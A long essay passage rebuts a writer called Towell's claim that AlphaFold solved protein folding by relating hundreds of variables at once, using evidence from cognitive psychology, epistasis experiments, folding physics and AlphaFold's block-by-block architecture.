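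With practice, chunks can become large. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon published an experiment in which chess players saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. A master replaced about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, almost all of the master's advantage disappeared. The advantage came from thousands of patterns the master had learned from real games, each covering several pieces, rather than from a better memory in general.

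It is hard to say how many variables such a player relates when a familiar position simply looks dangerous, because the player recognises the pattern without any sense of working through its parts. People recognise faces in the same way, and Miller noticed that this ability did not fit his number, since people can identify any one of several hundred faces but only about six tones. He suggested that this was because faces differ in many respects at once, while the tones differed in only one. Simple experiments gave this some support. People could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, compared with about ten positions of a point on a line. Two fully independent judgments would have allowed about 90, but the total does grow as the stimulus gains dimensions.

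The speed of perception is also an argument that it must be very wide. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people recognise a familiar object in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. A program that did one operation at a time would need far more than a hundred to recognise anything in a photograph, so the brain must do a huge number of operations in parallel. Perception therefore takes few sequential steps and does a lot of computation in each, like a forward pass through a neural network.

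In 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. A fast typist, for instance, presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The estimate measures how fast people produce choices, not how many inputs each choice depends on. Someone who says whether a photograph shows their mother produces a single bit, but combines information from all over the picture to do it.

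Towell accepts that people have such a parallel system beneath conscious thought, and the evidence supports this. Premise 1 is then roughly right about deliberate reasoning with unfamiliar variables, except that the number should be four or lower, but it is wrong about the human mind as a whole. Towell can still reply that the parallel system is no use for proteins, because it works on what people sense and what they have practised, and nobody can see a protein's shape by looking at a string of 300 letters standing for its amino acids.

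### What notes and programs add

One small study supports Towell's second premise, that notes add storage without helping people relate more at once. *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* describes a pilot experiment with matrix puzzles, in which people work out the missing pattern in a grid. People who can hold more in mind usually do better at these puzzles. The experimenters expected this capacity to matter less when participants had a sketchpad for partial solutions, but the results went against that expectation. If the connection does not come from having to remember partial solutions, it may come from having to relate things, as Towell would predict, though a pilot study can't settle the question.

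But people can achieve far more by working on a few items at a time than Towell allows, and Halford's own problems are an example. The size and direction of a five-way interaction among 32 bars can be found by subtraction. Someone writes down the heights, subtracts them in pairs, and then does the same with the differences until one number remains, much as in the pairwise addition of 512 numbers. This takes 31 subtractions, and a patient schoolchild could do it. The experts performed at chance because they could not hold the intermediate results in their heads. With paper, a person still handles only a few items at each step but can take many more steps without losing the earlier results.

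Halford said that if the world had five dimensions, we would not be able to understand it, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Perhaps nobody can picture five dimensions, but mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with five dimensions or five hundred, because algebra lets them treat each dimension as one more entry in a list. To find the distance between two points in five dimensions, for example, they square the five differences between their coordinates, add the squares and take the square root. Whether this counts as understanding depends on how much understanding requires a picture, but mathematicians certainly know something about the structure of these spaces.

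In both of these cases somebody had already found the right steps, which is often the harder part. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues gave people standard tests of problem-solving with each problem already split into its parts. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2021) reports that the problems then became "trivially easy". People who do badly on such tests can apparently carry out each step but have trouble dividing up the problem. This suggests revising premise 2 to say that a notebook can hold the results of dividing up a problem but cannot supply the division. Writing down all 500 variables doesn't help a person who has no way to divide up the problem.

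Perhaps only minds with little computing power need to divide problems up. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces the distinctive features of human thinking to three limits: on people's time to learn, on the computation a single brain can do, and on how much people can pass on to one another. On this view, people set subgoals because they can't compute all the way to the final goal. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, but the shortest solutions have so little structure that they resemble entries in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, with subgoals such as finishing one side first, and their methods fit into a short booklet.

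Griffiths agrees with Towell that machines may have a different type of intelligence from people, but gives another reason. The machine's solution to the cube looks alien because it draws on far more computation and storage than a person has. No step in it has to relate hundreds of variables at once. A person with a computer can use the same solution, even if they learn nothing from it about solving a cube by hand. The useful question for premise 2 is how much people contribute when a program does part of the relating on the type of problem that interests Towell.

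### Foldit

In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, a computer game about protein structure. Players see a three-dimensional model of a protein and can pull, twist or freeze parts of it. They compete for a score that rises as the estimated energy of the shape falls, because proteins usually settle into low-energy shapes. Most players have no training in biochemistry.

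In 2011 the researchers reported that players had helped to solve the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from a virus that infects monkeys. Crystallographers had failed to solve it for more than a decade. They had X-ray measurements from a crystal, but a standard way of turning these into a structure starts from a fairly accurate model, and none of the available models was good enough. The players received a rough and partly wrong model based on another type of measurement. Within about three weeks they produced a better one, which the crystallographers soon used to solve the structure.

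The software calculated the energy of every shape, which depends on interactions among all the atoms, and displayed clashes and gaps. It could also make many small adjustments automatically to improve the score. The players decided which larger rearrangements were worth trying, including ones that lowered the score at first. They also built on each other's results. One player improved the core of the protein, a second improved the packing inside that model, and a third made the final changes. No one had to keep all the interactions in mind, and automatic search alone had not found the answer.

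This is hard to reconcile with the strict form of premise 2. The protein had roughly a hundred residues, far more than anyone can relate deliberately, yet people with a suitable display made progress where the experts and their programs had not. Towell could answer that the program evaluated all the interactions and the players only steered. That describes the calculation fairly, but it doesn't explain how the players knew where to steer. The evidence is limited to one fairly small protein, however, and the players improved a model instead of predicting a structure from the sequence alone. Foldit shows that people can contribute to such problems, but not that they could have replaced AlphaFold.

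Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said in interviews that Foldit helped inspire AlphaFold. He was struck that amateurs had developed an intuition for how proteins fold. After DeepMind's Go program had captured some of the intuition of expert players, he thought a network might do the same for proteins. Hassabis thus describes AlphaFold as an attempt to extend an ability that people already had, whereas Towell presents it as something people have no access to. However, Hassabis's recollection of where the idea came from can't show that AlphaFold and Foldit players use the same procedure.

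The remaining contrast is between deliberate reasoning and trained perception, and people have both. A Foldit player may feel that a strand is in the wrong place without being able to say why. AlphaFold resembles trained perception much more than deliberate reasoning, so comparing it with a person reading a list of variables makes it look stranger than it is. But people and networks still differ greatly in training. Griffiths points out that everything a person learns has to come from less than a million hours of experience, and a Foldit player can spend only a small part of those hours looking at proteins. A network has no such limit, and its developers can train it on every structure that biologists have measured.

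## Whether protein structure can be worked out in small pieces

Towell says that anyone who works through a large problem a few variables at a time loses "precisely the information that matters". The even-heads rule for 500 coins would be lost this way because it leaves no trace in any smaller group of coins. Towell's argument works only if proteins resemble the coins and machines are good at finding this type of pattern, and the evidence is against both.

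### Why networks struggle with parity

Mathematicians call such a rule a parity. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the parity of a group of coins is the product of their values. Suppose someone secretly picks a group from 30 coins, and a network has to learn from examples to predict that group's product. There are 2³⁰ possible groups, or about a billion.

Nearly all networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its errors, then changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. How much the program can learn about the secret group depends on how strongly the correct answers correlate with functions the network can already compute. No function correlates well with many parities. Its squared correlations with all billion parities add up to at most 1, so they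 average at most about one in a billion. The program therefore makes almost the same changes whichever group the person picked. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a version of this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). In their experiments, networks did no better than chance once there were about 30 coins.

A person with paper does better, and can find the group by eliminating unknowns, as with the 500 coins. (The method breaks down if some of the examples are wrong, so this is not much use with real data.)

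Gradient descent learns a large pattern much more easily when smaller patterns lead up to it. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues (2021) studied "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is a coin flip. Here x₁ correlates with the answer by itself, so the network can learn it first. Getting from x₁ to x₁x₂ then takes only one multiplication, and getting to x₁x₂x₃ takes one more. They proved that a suitable network can learn long staircases in a reasonable time, although it could not do so for the last product alone. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a paper on protein models, cites similar evidence that transformers, the networks built around attention, learn dependencies among a few variables before dependencies among many.

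AlphaFold also learned by gradient descent, so its success is some evidence that small groups of residues contain information about a protein's structure. Otherwise, training would have had almost nothing to start from.

### Correlation without contact

The clues to a protein's structure seem to be mostly in pairs, but one pair often can't be interpreted without the others. Suppose, for example, that A influences B and B influences C, and that neighbours in this chain have a correlation of 0.8. A and C then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though neither affects the other directly. Someone who measured only A and C would probably conclude that they were directly linked.

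Someone who also has the other two correlations can correct the mistake. The part of the A–C correlation that passes through B is 0.8 × 0.8, and subtracting it from 0.64 leaves zero. The same calculation for A and B, allowing for C, gives 0.8 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.288, which becomes about 0.62 after rescaling. A and B therefore have a coupling, a direct dependence that remains after accounting for everything else, and A and C do not. Working this out required all three correlations together, although each one came from a single pair.

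With hundreds of variables, there are many indirect routes between any two. For variables related in this simple way, the standard solution is to put every correlation into one square table and calculate its inverse, where the entry for any pair without a coupling is zero.

Biologists face this problem when they compare related proteins. If two residues touch in the folded protein and one mutates into something bulkier, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Researchers can look for such paired changes in a multiple sequence alignment, a table that lines up related proteins from many species position by position. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) traces the idea to a 1994 paper. For years the method worked badly, for the reason the chain illustrates. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by one of the reviewers of the AlphaFold 2 paper, explains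 that two residues may look correlated only because both interact with a third.

Direct coupling analysis deals with this by giving each position i a preference hᵢ(a) for each amino acid a, and each pair of positions i and j a coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) for each combination of amino acids a and b. The probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(Σhᵢ + ΣJᵢⱼ), where the sums run over the preferences and couplings that apply to that sequence. A computer then finds values that reproduce how often each amino acid and each pair of amino acids occurs in the alignment. A protein with 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions and about two million couplings, but no term involves more than two residues.

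In 2011, Faruck Morcos and colleagues made the method fast enough for general use by calculating the couplings from the inverse of one large table. They tested it on 131 protein families, and in most of them the strongest couplings reproduced the overall pattern of contacts. In the same year, seven years before the first AlphaFold, Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues combined the couplings with standard knowledge about chemical bonds to calculate the complete shapes of 15 proteins with 50 to 260 residues. Their structures were wrong by 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least two thirds of each protein. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a hydrogen atom.)

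An earlier laboratory experiment suggests that correlations between pairs of positions can be enough to specify a fold as well as to predict one. In 2005 Michael Socolich, Rama Ranganathan and colleagues designed artificial versions of the WW domain, a protein unit of about 35 residues. Some of the sequences kept only the frequency of each amino acid at each position, and none of these folded. Others also kept the pair correlations, and roughly a quarter of these folded. The natural sequences they tested folded more often, so the pair correlations may have left something out, and a unit this small is an easy case.

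In direct coupling analysis, a computer inverts the table by multiplying and subtracting two numbers at a time, like any other calculation on bits. Towell could object that the method considers the whole protein at once because it needs every pair, but that is true only of the data. For 100 residues, the table has 2,000 rows, and inverting it takes around eight billion multiplications. A person could do any one of these steps, but there are too many to do by hand. At one multiplication a second, they would take about 250 years, whereas a computer needs seconds.

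*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* describes early versions of the method as needing a lot of computation, lacking statistical power and depending heavily on the number of known sequences. They were also much less accurate than AlphaFold 2, which Rothman says has a median error of 0.96 ångströms. Analysing pairs together reveals the rough shape of many proteins, but these results alone can't show that the remaining accuracy also comes from pairs.

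### Interactions among mutations

Biologists can test more directly how many residues act together by changing several of them and measuring the result. Two mutations interact when their effects don't simply add up, like flavour and freshness in the cake example. Biologists call this epistasis. *Massively parallel genetic perturbation suggests the energetic structure of an amyloid-β transition state* reports that mutations in touching residues often interact, while the effects of mutations in residues that aren't touching normally just add up.

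*Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports a three-way interaction in GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. When position 39 held isoleucine, a mutation at position 41 and another at position 54 did better together than their separate effects predicted, but when it held tyrosine or tryptophan, they did worse than predicted. Studying positions 41 and 54 alone could not have revealed this.

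*The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 datasets to find out how much such cases matter. The datasets cover antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. Each has between 32 and 160,000 possible variants, which differ at 3 to 16 positions. The analysis starts from the average over all variants, adds an effect for each amino acid at each position, then one for each pair, and so on. It also includes an S-shaped curve, because mutations can't do further damage to a protein that has already stopped working, and instruments can't register values beyond a certain range.

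Single effects explained a median of 91% of the variation among variants held back for testing. Single and pair effects together explained a median of 96%, and at least 92% in every dataset. Adding the effects of groups of three typically gained about two percentage points. In a green fluorescent protein, five of the 13 altered positions tightly surround the part that glows, and nine of the ten possible pairs among them interact. Single and pair effects at those five positions accounted for 86% of the variation in brightness, though one might expect such a cluster to work only as a whole.

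In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) studied many more mutations at once. They picked 34 mutations in GRB2-SH3, a small human protein domain. These mutations can combine in 2³⁴ ways, or about 17 billion. For a sample of these combinations, they measured how much of the protein was present in yeast cells, and they repeated the experiment with smaller sets of mutations and with a larger protein, SRC. Their models add up changes in folding energy and convert the total into the fraction of protein that folds.

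| Mutations combined | Variants measured | Variation explained by single effects | With pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 positions in GRB2-SH3 | 129,320 | 63% | 72% |
| 15 positions in GRB2-SH3 | 31,936 | 93% | nearly all |
| 4 positions in GRB2-SH3, any amino acid | 138,157 | – | 93% |
| 15 positions in SRC | 31,557 | – | 87% |

The larger model uses only 596 numbers to describe the 17 billion variants that the 34 mutations can produce. The five strongest pair interactions were all between residues within 5.5 ångströms of each other, so the interactions reflect the protein's physical structure. An older model, fitted only to proteins with one or two mutations, still explained half the variation among proteins that nearly all had 13 or more.

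But the fit was worse for 34 mutations than for 15, and Faure and colleagues take this as a hint that larger groups matter more as sequences become less alike. The choice of mutations may also have made the results look simpler than usual. The researchers chose a set that would leave the protein folded, using a model that assumes the effects of mutations add up. This was reasonable because almost all random combinations of ten mutations destroy the fold, but it probably favoured mutations that don't interfere with each other.

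### The case for larger groups

In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied to an earlier draft of the paper by Park and colleagues, which had reused some of their data. They accept that single mutations and pairs often explain almost all the variation, but deny that this makes larger groups unimportant. In one of their examples, two mutations have no effect separately but together raise a measurement from 0 to 1. The effect comes entirely from the combination, yet single effects explain two thirds of the variation among the four variants. For three mutations that work only when all are present, single effects and pairs explain six sevenths of the variation, or 86%, by the same calculation.

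A high percentage therefore can't rule out three-way interactions. But interactions of this type don't help Towell's argument much, because they can be partly detected from single mutations and pairs. In the three-mutation case, one of the eight variants works. The odds rise to one in four among variants with the first mutation, and to one in two among those with the first and second. A researcher who looked at one mutation at a time would notice that each improves the odds. If the rule were a parity, singles and pairs would explain nothing, so parities can account for little in datasets where singles and pairs explain at least 92%.

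The two groups also disagree about the S-shaped curve. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of variants show no measurable binding. Single effects explain 1% of the variation without the curve and 97% with it. Dupic and colleagues think the curve can hide real biology, because an antibody may need several contacts before it binds at all. Park and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no such limit and found that the curve did not absorb genuine interactions. This dispute hardly affects Towell's argument, because a person can add up a short list of effects and check whether the total passes a threshold, even if biologists call the result an interaction.

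Other studies find that interactions among three or more mutations are common. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* reports at least one statistically significant interaction among four or more mutations in every dataset, even after correcting for curves of this sort. Many of these interactions had effects as large as those between pairs. Sethi and Zou, in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, used a neural network to analyse ten datasets. Single mutations explained most of the variation, and groups of three or more contributed between a negligible amount and 60% of the part due to interactions. These figures are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, because if single mutations explain 90% of the variation, 60% of the rest is only 6% of the total. One reviewer of Sethi and Zou's paper complained that it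 did not define its groupings clearly.

Small percentages can still matter if they concern the variants people care about. Most variants of a protein don't work, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the few that do. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* reports that in variants that strongly switched on their target gene, interactions supplied on average 64% of the score needed. That figure combines pairs with larger groups, so it shows that interactions matter but not that the larger groups are necessary.

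There is some evidence that neural networks pick up the larger interactions. *ORBIT-FMIB* cites work by Tsui and Aghazadeh, who recovered them from the outputs of ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences much as a language model is trained on text. But good predictions alone don't show that a network has learned these interactions. preLights, a site where scientists discuss new preprints, describes a dispute over MULTI-evolve, a method whose developers said it could learn interactions in any protein. Critics pointed out that the developers had not compared it with a model that just adds up single effects.

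*Fluctuations and the limit of predictability in protein evolution* (2024) cites several studies in which the effect of a mutation came mainly from many weak interactions with residues all along the chain. This may be the finding most favourable to Towell, because nobody could understand such an effect by examining only the few strongest interactions. A person could still calculate it by adding the weak interactions to a running total one at a time.

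All these experiments start with a protein that already has a shape and test what happens when a few residues change, which is a different problem from predicting the shape. Park and colleagues point out that their datasets held most of each protein constant, so each protein either kept its fold or lost it. Interactions among many residues might still decide which fold a sequence adopts, and a dataset would have to include several folds to reveal them. The mutation experiments therefore can't refute premise 4, though they do count against the assumption that proteins generally can't be analysed a few residues at a time.

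### How a chain finds its shape

Folding itself provides another test, because a protein has to get from its sequence to its structure by some physical process. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed with a small enzyme that the sequence can determine the fold without further genetic information. Rothman explains that this turned folding into the physics problem of finding the lowest-energy shape the chain can reach.

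Finding that shape by trial and error would take too long. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this problem in 1969, and it is now known as Levinthal's paradox. If each of 100 residues can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins of this size often fold within seconds.

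Proteins must therefore fold without trying every possible shape, and they could do this by folding in parts. If the same chain were made of ten pieces of ten residues, and each piece could settle independently, there would be only 10 × 3¹⁰, or 590,490, shapes to try. At the same speed, this would take less than a ten-millionth of a second. Real pieces are not independent, since many are stable only when they rest against others, but even a moderate tendency for local parts to settle early shortens the search enormously.

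Experiments provide some evidence that proteins fold in stages. Walter Englander and colleagues put proteins in heavy water, where exposed hydrogen atoms in the chain gradually swap places with a heavier form of hydrogen. Folded regions protect the hydrogen atoms inside them from this exchange. In cytochrome c, a protein of about 100 residues, the atoms lost their protection in groups, which suggested that the protein consists of five units that each fold or unfold as a whole. The units appear to form in order, with earlier ones supporting later ones.

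It is less clear whether most proteins fold in a fixed order. Rothman thinks there is probably no single route, and notes that many large proteins fold efficiently only with the help of other proteins, called chaperones. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* says that biologists have very few experimental examples of complete folding pathways. Levinthal's paradox shows that proteins don't try every shape, but it doesn't show how neatly folding divides into smaller steps.

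Computer simulations give clearer evidence about width. The usual method calculates the forces on each atom by adding up terms that involve two, three or four atoms, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, David Shaw and colleagues used a purpose-built computer to simulate 12 small proteins with 10 to 80 residues. The proteins repeatedly folded into shapes close to those measured in experiments. Direct simulation is narrow, because no term involves more than four atoms. But its serial depth is enormous, because simulating one thousandth of a second takes several hundred billion rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. For these proteins at least, Towell's claim that the interactions are "non-decomposable" is wrong, although nobody could work out a structure by hand this way.

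### Three equals one plus two

Researchers have also divided up the prediction problem. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023) argue in *3 = 1 + 2* that this division eventually solved it. The "3" is the three-dimensional structure, the "1" is a one-dimensional list of angles describing the chain's local shape at each residue, and the "2" is a two-dimensional table of the distances between residues.

Progress on both parts began well before AlphaFold. Over around 15 years, researchers reduced the average error in predicting one important angle from 54 to 20 degrees. In 1993 researchers began using related sequences to predict whether each residue belonged to a spiral, a flat strand or neither, and accuracy eventually reached 87%, close to the theoretical limit. Predictions of which residues touch improved sharply around 2016, when researchers combined direct coupling analysis with deep neural networks.

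The improvement was much less visible in complete structures. On the hardest targets in CASP, a blind contest held every two years, the typical score rose only from about 27 in 1996 to 32 in 2016. A score above 85 roughly matches experiments, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that the field would have needed another 212 years to reach 85 at that rate. The first AlphaFold reached about 65 in 2018 by predicting angles and distances and then searching for a shape that fitted both. AlphaFold 2 reached about 85 in 2020 with a single network that learned its own intermediate descriptions of residues and pairs.

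The last step, working out a structure from distances, can certainly be done in small pieces. Once four residues that don't lie in one plane are placed, the distances from a fifth residue to those four fix its position exactly. A person could place every residue of a 500-residue protein this way, considering only five at a time and using fewer than 2,000 distances. In practice, predicted distances contain errors that would build up from one residue to the next, so programs adjust the whole structure repeatedly.

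The earlier step is harder to judge, because a distance involves only two residues but the best networks predicted it from information about the whole protein. The history in *3 = 1 + 2* therefore doesn't show that each part was easy to work out from a few residues. Zhou and colleagues also developed several of the angle-prediction methods they credit, and they acknowledge that AlphaFold 2 did not use the two parts the way its predecessor did. Their history does show that people can define, measure and improve intermediate results separately, which is hard to reconcile with Towell's description of a structure that exists only in the whole.

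### Why people failed for so long

Towell says people failed, even with supercomputers, because the problem "does not fit through our bottleneck". But the programs that researchers ran on those supercomputers had no limit of four or seven items. They calculated the energy of whole proteins, including interactions among thousands of atoms, and still failed, so more was missing than the ability to take every residue into account.

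The historical accounts give more ordinary causes. Zhou and colleagues mention the huge number of possible shapes and the lack of an accurate energy function. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* also cites crude energy functions, along with landscapes full of false minima, which are shapes with lower energy than similar shapes but not the lowest overall. Even a perfect search may choose the wrong shape if the energy function is slightly wrong. Rothman adds that direct calculation remained infeasible for all but the simplest proteins even as computing power grew exponentially.

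Data were also scarce. The idea of finding contacts from paired mutations dates from 1994, but it needed large alignments, which became available only as DNA sequencing grew cheaper. According to the essay, some researchers attribute most of the progress in contact prediction during the 2010s to the growth of sequence databases. AlphaFold 2 also trained on about 170,000 structures that several generations of biologists had measured. In 1980, even someone with unlimited working memory would have lacked both the alignments and the measured structures.

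The organisation of the field probably slowed progress too. According to the essay, hardly anyone in structural biology was using deep learning before 2018, and groups withheld their advances until the next CASP contest, so others had to rediscover them. Computing power seems to have been less of an obstacle by then. Zhou and colleagues say that training AlphaFold 2 was beyond most university groups, but the essay's figure for the cost is only about $80,000 in 2026 prices.

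Towell's one good reply is that people wrote the energy functions that failed, and perhaps couldn't write a better one because the right function has too many interacting parts for anyone to think of. AlphaFold's developers avoided this problem by letting a network learn from examples. The reply is probably partly right, since learned functions outperformed handwritten ones by a wide margin. But a function can be too long for anyone to write down even if each part is simple, as with the two million couplings in direct coupling analysis. The reply explains why people needed machine learning without showing that the machine had to relate hundreds of residues in one step.

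Zhou and colleagues report that methods limited to a single sequence correctly classified the local shape of only about 74% of residues, even with advanced deep learning, compared with 87% for methods that also used related sequences. A network can relate all the residues of a protein to one another with or without related sequences, so the difference suggests that accuracy depends on more than how many residues a network can consider together.

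## How AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a structure

Towell's fifth premise is that AlphaFold succeeded by considering all parts of a protein together. DeepMind published the design in enough detail for anyone to check this. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that revises its estimates for every pair of residues in parallel, so "together" describes the timing fairly well, although a prediction takes hundreds of rounds of revision, one after another. But the word poorly describes how much of the protein each step considers, because each elementary revision combines information about only two or three residues.

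The method works. In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was about a third of the next best entry's, which was 2.8 ångströms. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that had no close relative in the training data and whose structures became public after the cutoff for those data. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

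### Two tables and 48 blocks

AlphaFold 2 receives a protein's sequence, a multiple sequence alignment of its relatives and, where they exist, the measured structures of a few related proteins. It builds two tables from these inputs. The first has a row for every sequence in the alignment and a column for every residue. The second, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein of 500 residues has 250,000 entries. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers, and training determines what the numbers stand for.

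A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls Evoformer blocks, then revises both tables. Each block applies several operations in a fixed order, beginning with attention within the alignment.

The next operation carries information from the alignment to the pair table. For positions i and j, the network multiplies the numbers for i by the numbers for j within each related sequence, then adds the products across all sequences. Suppose position 10 holds a positive charge in some species and a negative one in others, and position 200 always holds the opposite charge. If we write the charges as +1 and −1, the product is −1 in every sequence, so 1,000 sequences give a total of −1,000. If the two charges varied independently, the products would mostly cancel. Direct coupling analysis starts from similar statistics, but AlphaFold learns which properties to compare and repeats the comparison in every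 block with updated numbers.

The network also uses the pair table to adjust the attention weights between residues when it updates the alignment table. Evidence about one pair can therefore change how the network processes the alignment in the next block.

### Revising one pair from two others

Distance estimates for different pairs have to be consistent, because most tables of distances don't describe any possible shape. Suppose A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C. The distance from A to C must then be between 1, if C lies on the line between A and B, and 9, if B lies between A and C. Now add a point D that is 2 units from both A and C, which means A and C can't be more than 4 units apart. Considering only three points at a time, first A, B and C and then A, D and C, has narrowed the range from 1–9 to 1–4.

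Jumper and colleagues designed the central operation of the Evoformer with this constraint in mind. To update the entry for residues i and j, the network multiplies the entry for i and k by the entry for j and k, for each residue k, and adds up the products. If each entry were a single number, 1 for residues that touch and 0 for residues that don't, the sum would count how many residues touch both i and j. A high count would suggest that i and j are close too. The real entries are lists of learned numbers, so the network can combine other information in the same way, and it doesn't have to apply the rule about distances exactly.

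Each block also contains a version of the triangle operation that uses attention. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with either version alone still predicted structures accurately, but networks with both were more accurate.

Each product relates three residues. The sum covers every residue in the protein, but, as with attention, it only adds up many small products, none of which depends on any other.

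These narrow steps can quickly connect distant parts of a chain. Suppose the pair table initially contained information only about neighbours. One round of triangle updates would extend it to residues two places apart, by combining the entry for A and B with the entry for B and C. The next round could combine two of these results to reach residues four places apart, and the distance could keep doubling with each round. After nine rounds it would be 512 places, so every pair in a protein of 500 residues would have received some information. Each block has more than one triangle operation, so this takes only a few blocks.

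In practice AlphaFold starts with much more information, because the alignment supplies clues about distant pairs. The triangles spread these clues to other pairs, so a single contact restricts a patch of the table. For example, neighbouring residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart, so if residues 10 and 200 are within 8 ångströms of each other, residues 11 and 201 must be within 8 + 3.8 + 3.8 = 15.6 ångströms.

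### Building the shape

After the last block, the network's structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and starts with all the pieces at the same point. It then repeatedly moves and turns each piece, using the pair table and the current positions of the other pieces.

Jumper and colleagues deliberately let the module break the chain while it does this. In a connected chain, moving one residue in the middle of a loop would mean moving many others to keep the loop closed. Without that restriction, the module can adjust each part locally. So DeepMind made the problem easier by temporarily ignoring a dependence among many residues. Towell's account would hardly lead us to expect this. A later phase of training penalises breaks in the chain, and a conventional physics program repairs those that remain.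 The repairs make the structure look more plausible but don't make it more accurate by the usual measures.

The network then feeds its results back into the first block and runs again. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling and report that it contributes markedly to accuracy. In the runs they analysed, the network went through its 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 blocks in sequence. Each block applies at least four operations one after another, so the serial depth is at least 768 operations, not counting the structure module.

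### Watching the structure improve

To see how AlphaFold's work is spread across its network, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks while leaving the main network unchanged. The network runs these blocks four times, so this gave them 192 intermediate structures for each protein. After the first few blocks, the structures improved smoothly in small steps until they stopped getting better.

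The network needed many more blocks for some proteins than for others. For LmrP, a bacterial protein of 408 residues, it found the right shape for both halves within the first few blocks and spent longer adjusting how they fitted together. For ORF8, a protein of 106 residues from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the spirals and strands many times and needed nearly its full depth to reach a good structure. LmrP has about 15 times as many pairs of residues as ORF8, so the number of pairs can't explain why ORF8 took longer.

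The largest published example is a protein with 2,180 residues. Some of its domains, the compact units that make up a large protein, took shape quickly, while others took much longer. In another example, the domains settled early but their arrangement kept changing. Solving the parts of a large problem and then fitting them together is a familiar method, although in AlphaFold the two steps overlap.

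The extra structure modules show what structure one could extract from the tables at each point, but they don't prove that the main network uses the same information in the same form. Still, if AlphaFold worked out a protein's whole structure in a single step, processing all its parts at once, it should not have needed most of the 192 blocks for ORF8.

The network also learns in stages during training. Outside researchers can study this with OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2 that they can retrain. On 90 protein domains from a later CASP contest, OpenFold had a mean score of 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 had 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*, so findings about one probably apply to the other. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (Jänes and Beltrao, 2024) reports that the OpenFold team saw the predicted structures go from essentially one-dimensional to flat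 to three-dimensional as training progressed. The network learned the details of spirals and strands last, after the overall path of the chain was roughly right. This is surprising, since older programs could predict those local shapes reasonably well from the sequence alone. Still, one would expect gradient descent to produce a crude version of the whole first and then refine it.

### AlphaFold 3 removes noise step by step

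AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. It processes the alignment in only four blocks, fewer than AlphaFold 2, and these pass what they extract to the pair table. Another 48 blocks then revise that table largely as in AlphaFold 2.

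The bigger change is that AlphaFold 3 produces coordinates by diffusion, a technique common in image generators. During training, the program displaces the atoms of a known structure at random, and the network learns to predict where they were. The network can recover only the general arrangement when the displacements are large, but has to get details such as the angles between bonds right when they are small. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and corrects them a little at a time, so the overall shape emerges first and the fine detail last. Each step works on the positions left by the previous one, so the computation is again serial, this time on the atoms' coordinates.

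Because the starting positions are random, repeated runs can give different structures, which the program ranks by confidence scores it computes. For antibodies bound to their targets, Abramson and colleagues found that the top-ranked structure kept improving as they increased the number of random seeds from five to 1,000. Each run has the same width and depth, so the improvement comes from more attempts. For most other molecules, extra attempts helped much less.

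### What the intermediate results mean

A step that combines very few things can still make no sense to a person, as with a neuron in the single-layer network for multiplication. Two groups have recently examined whether the intermediate results inside protein networks mean anything biologists would recognise.

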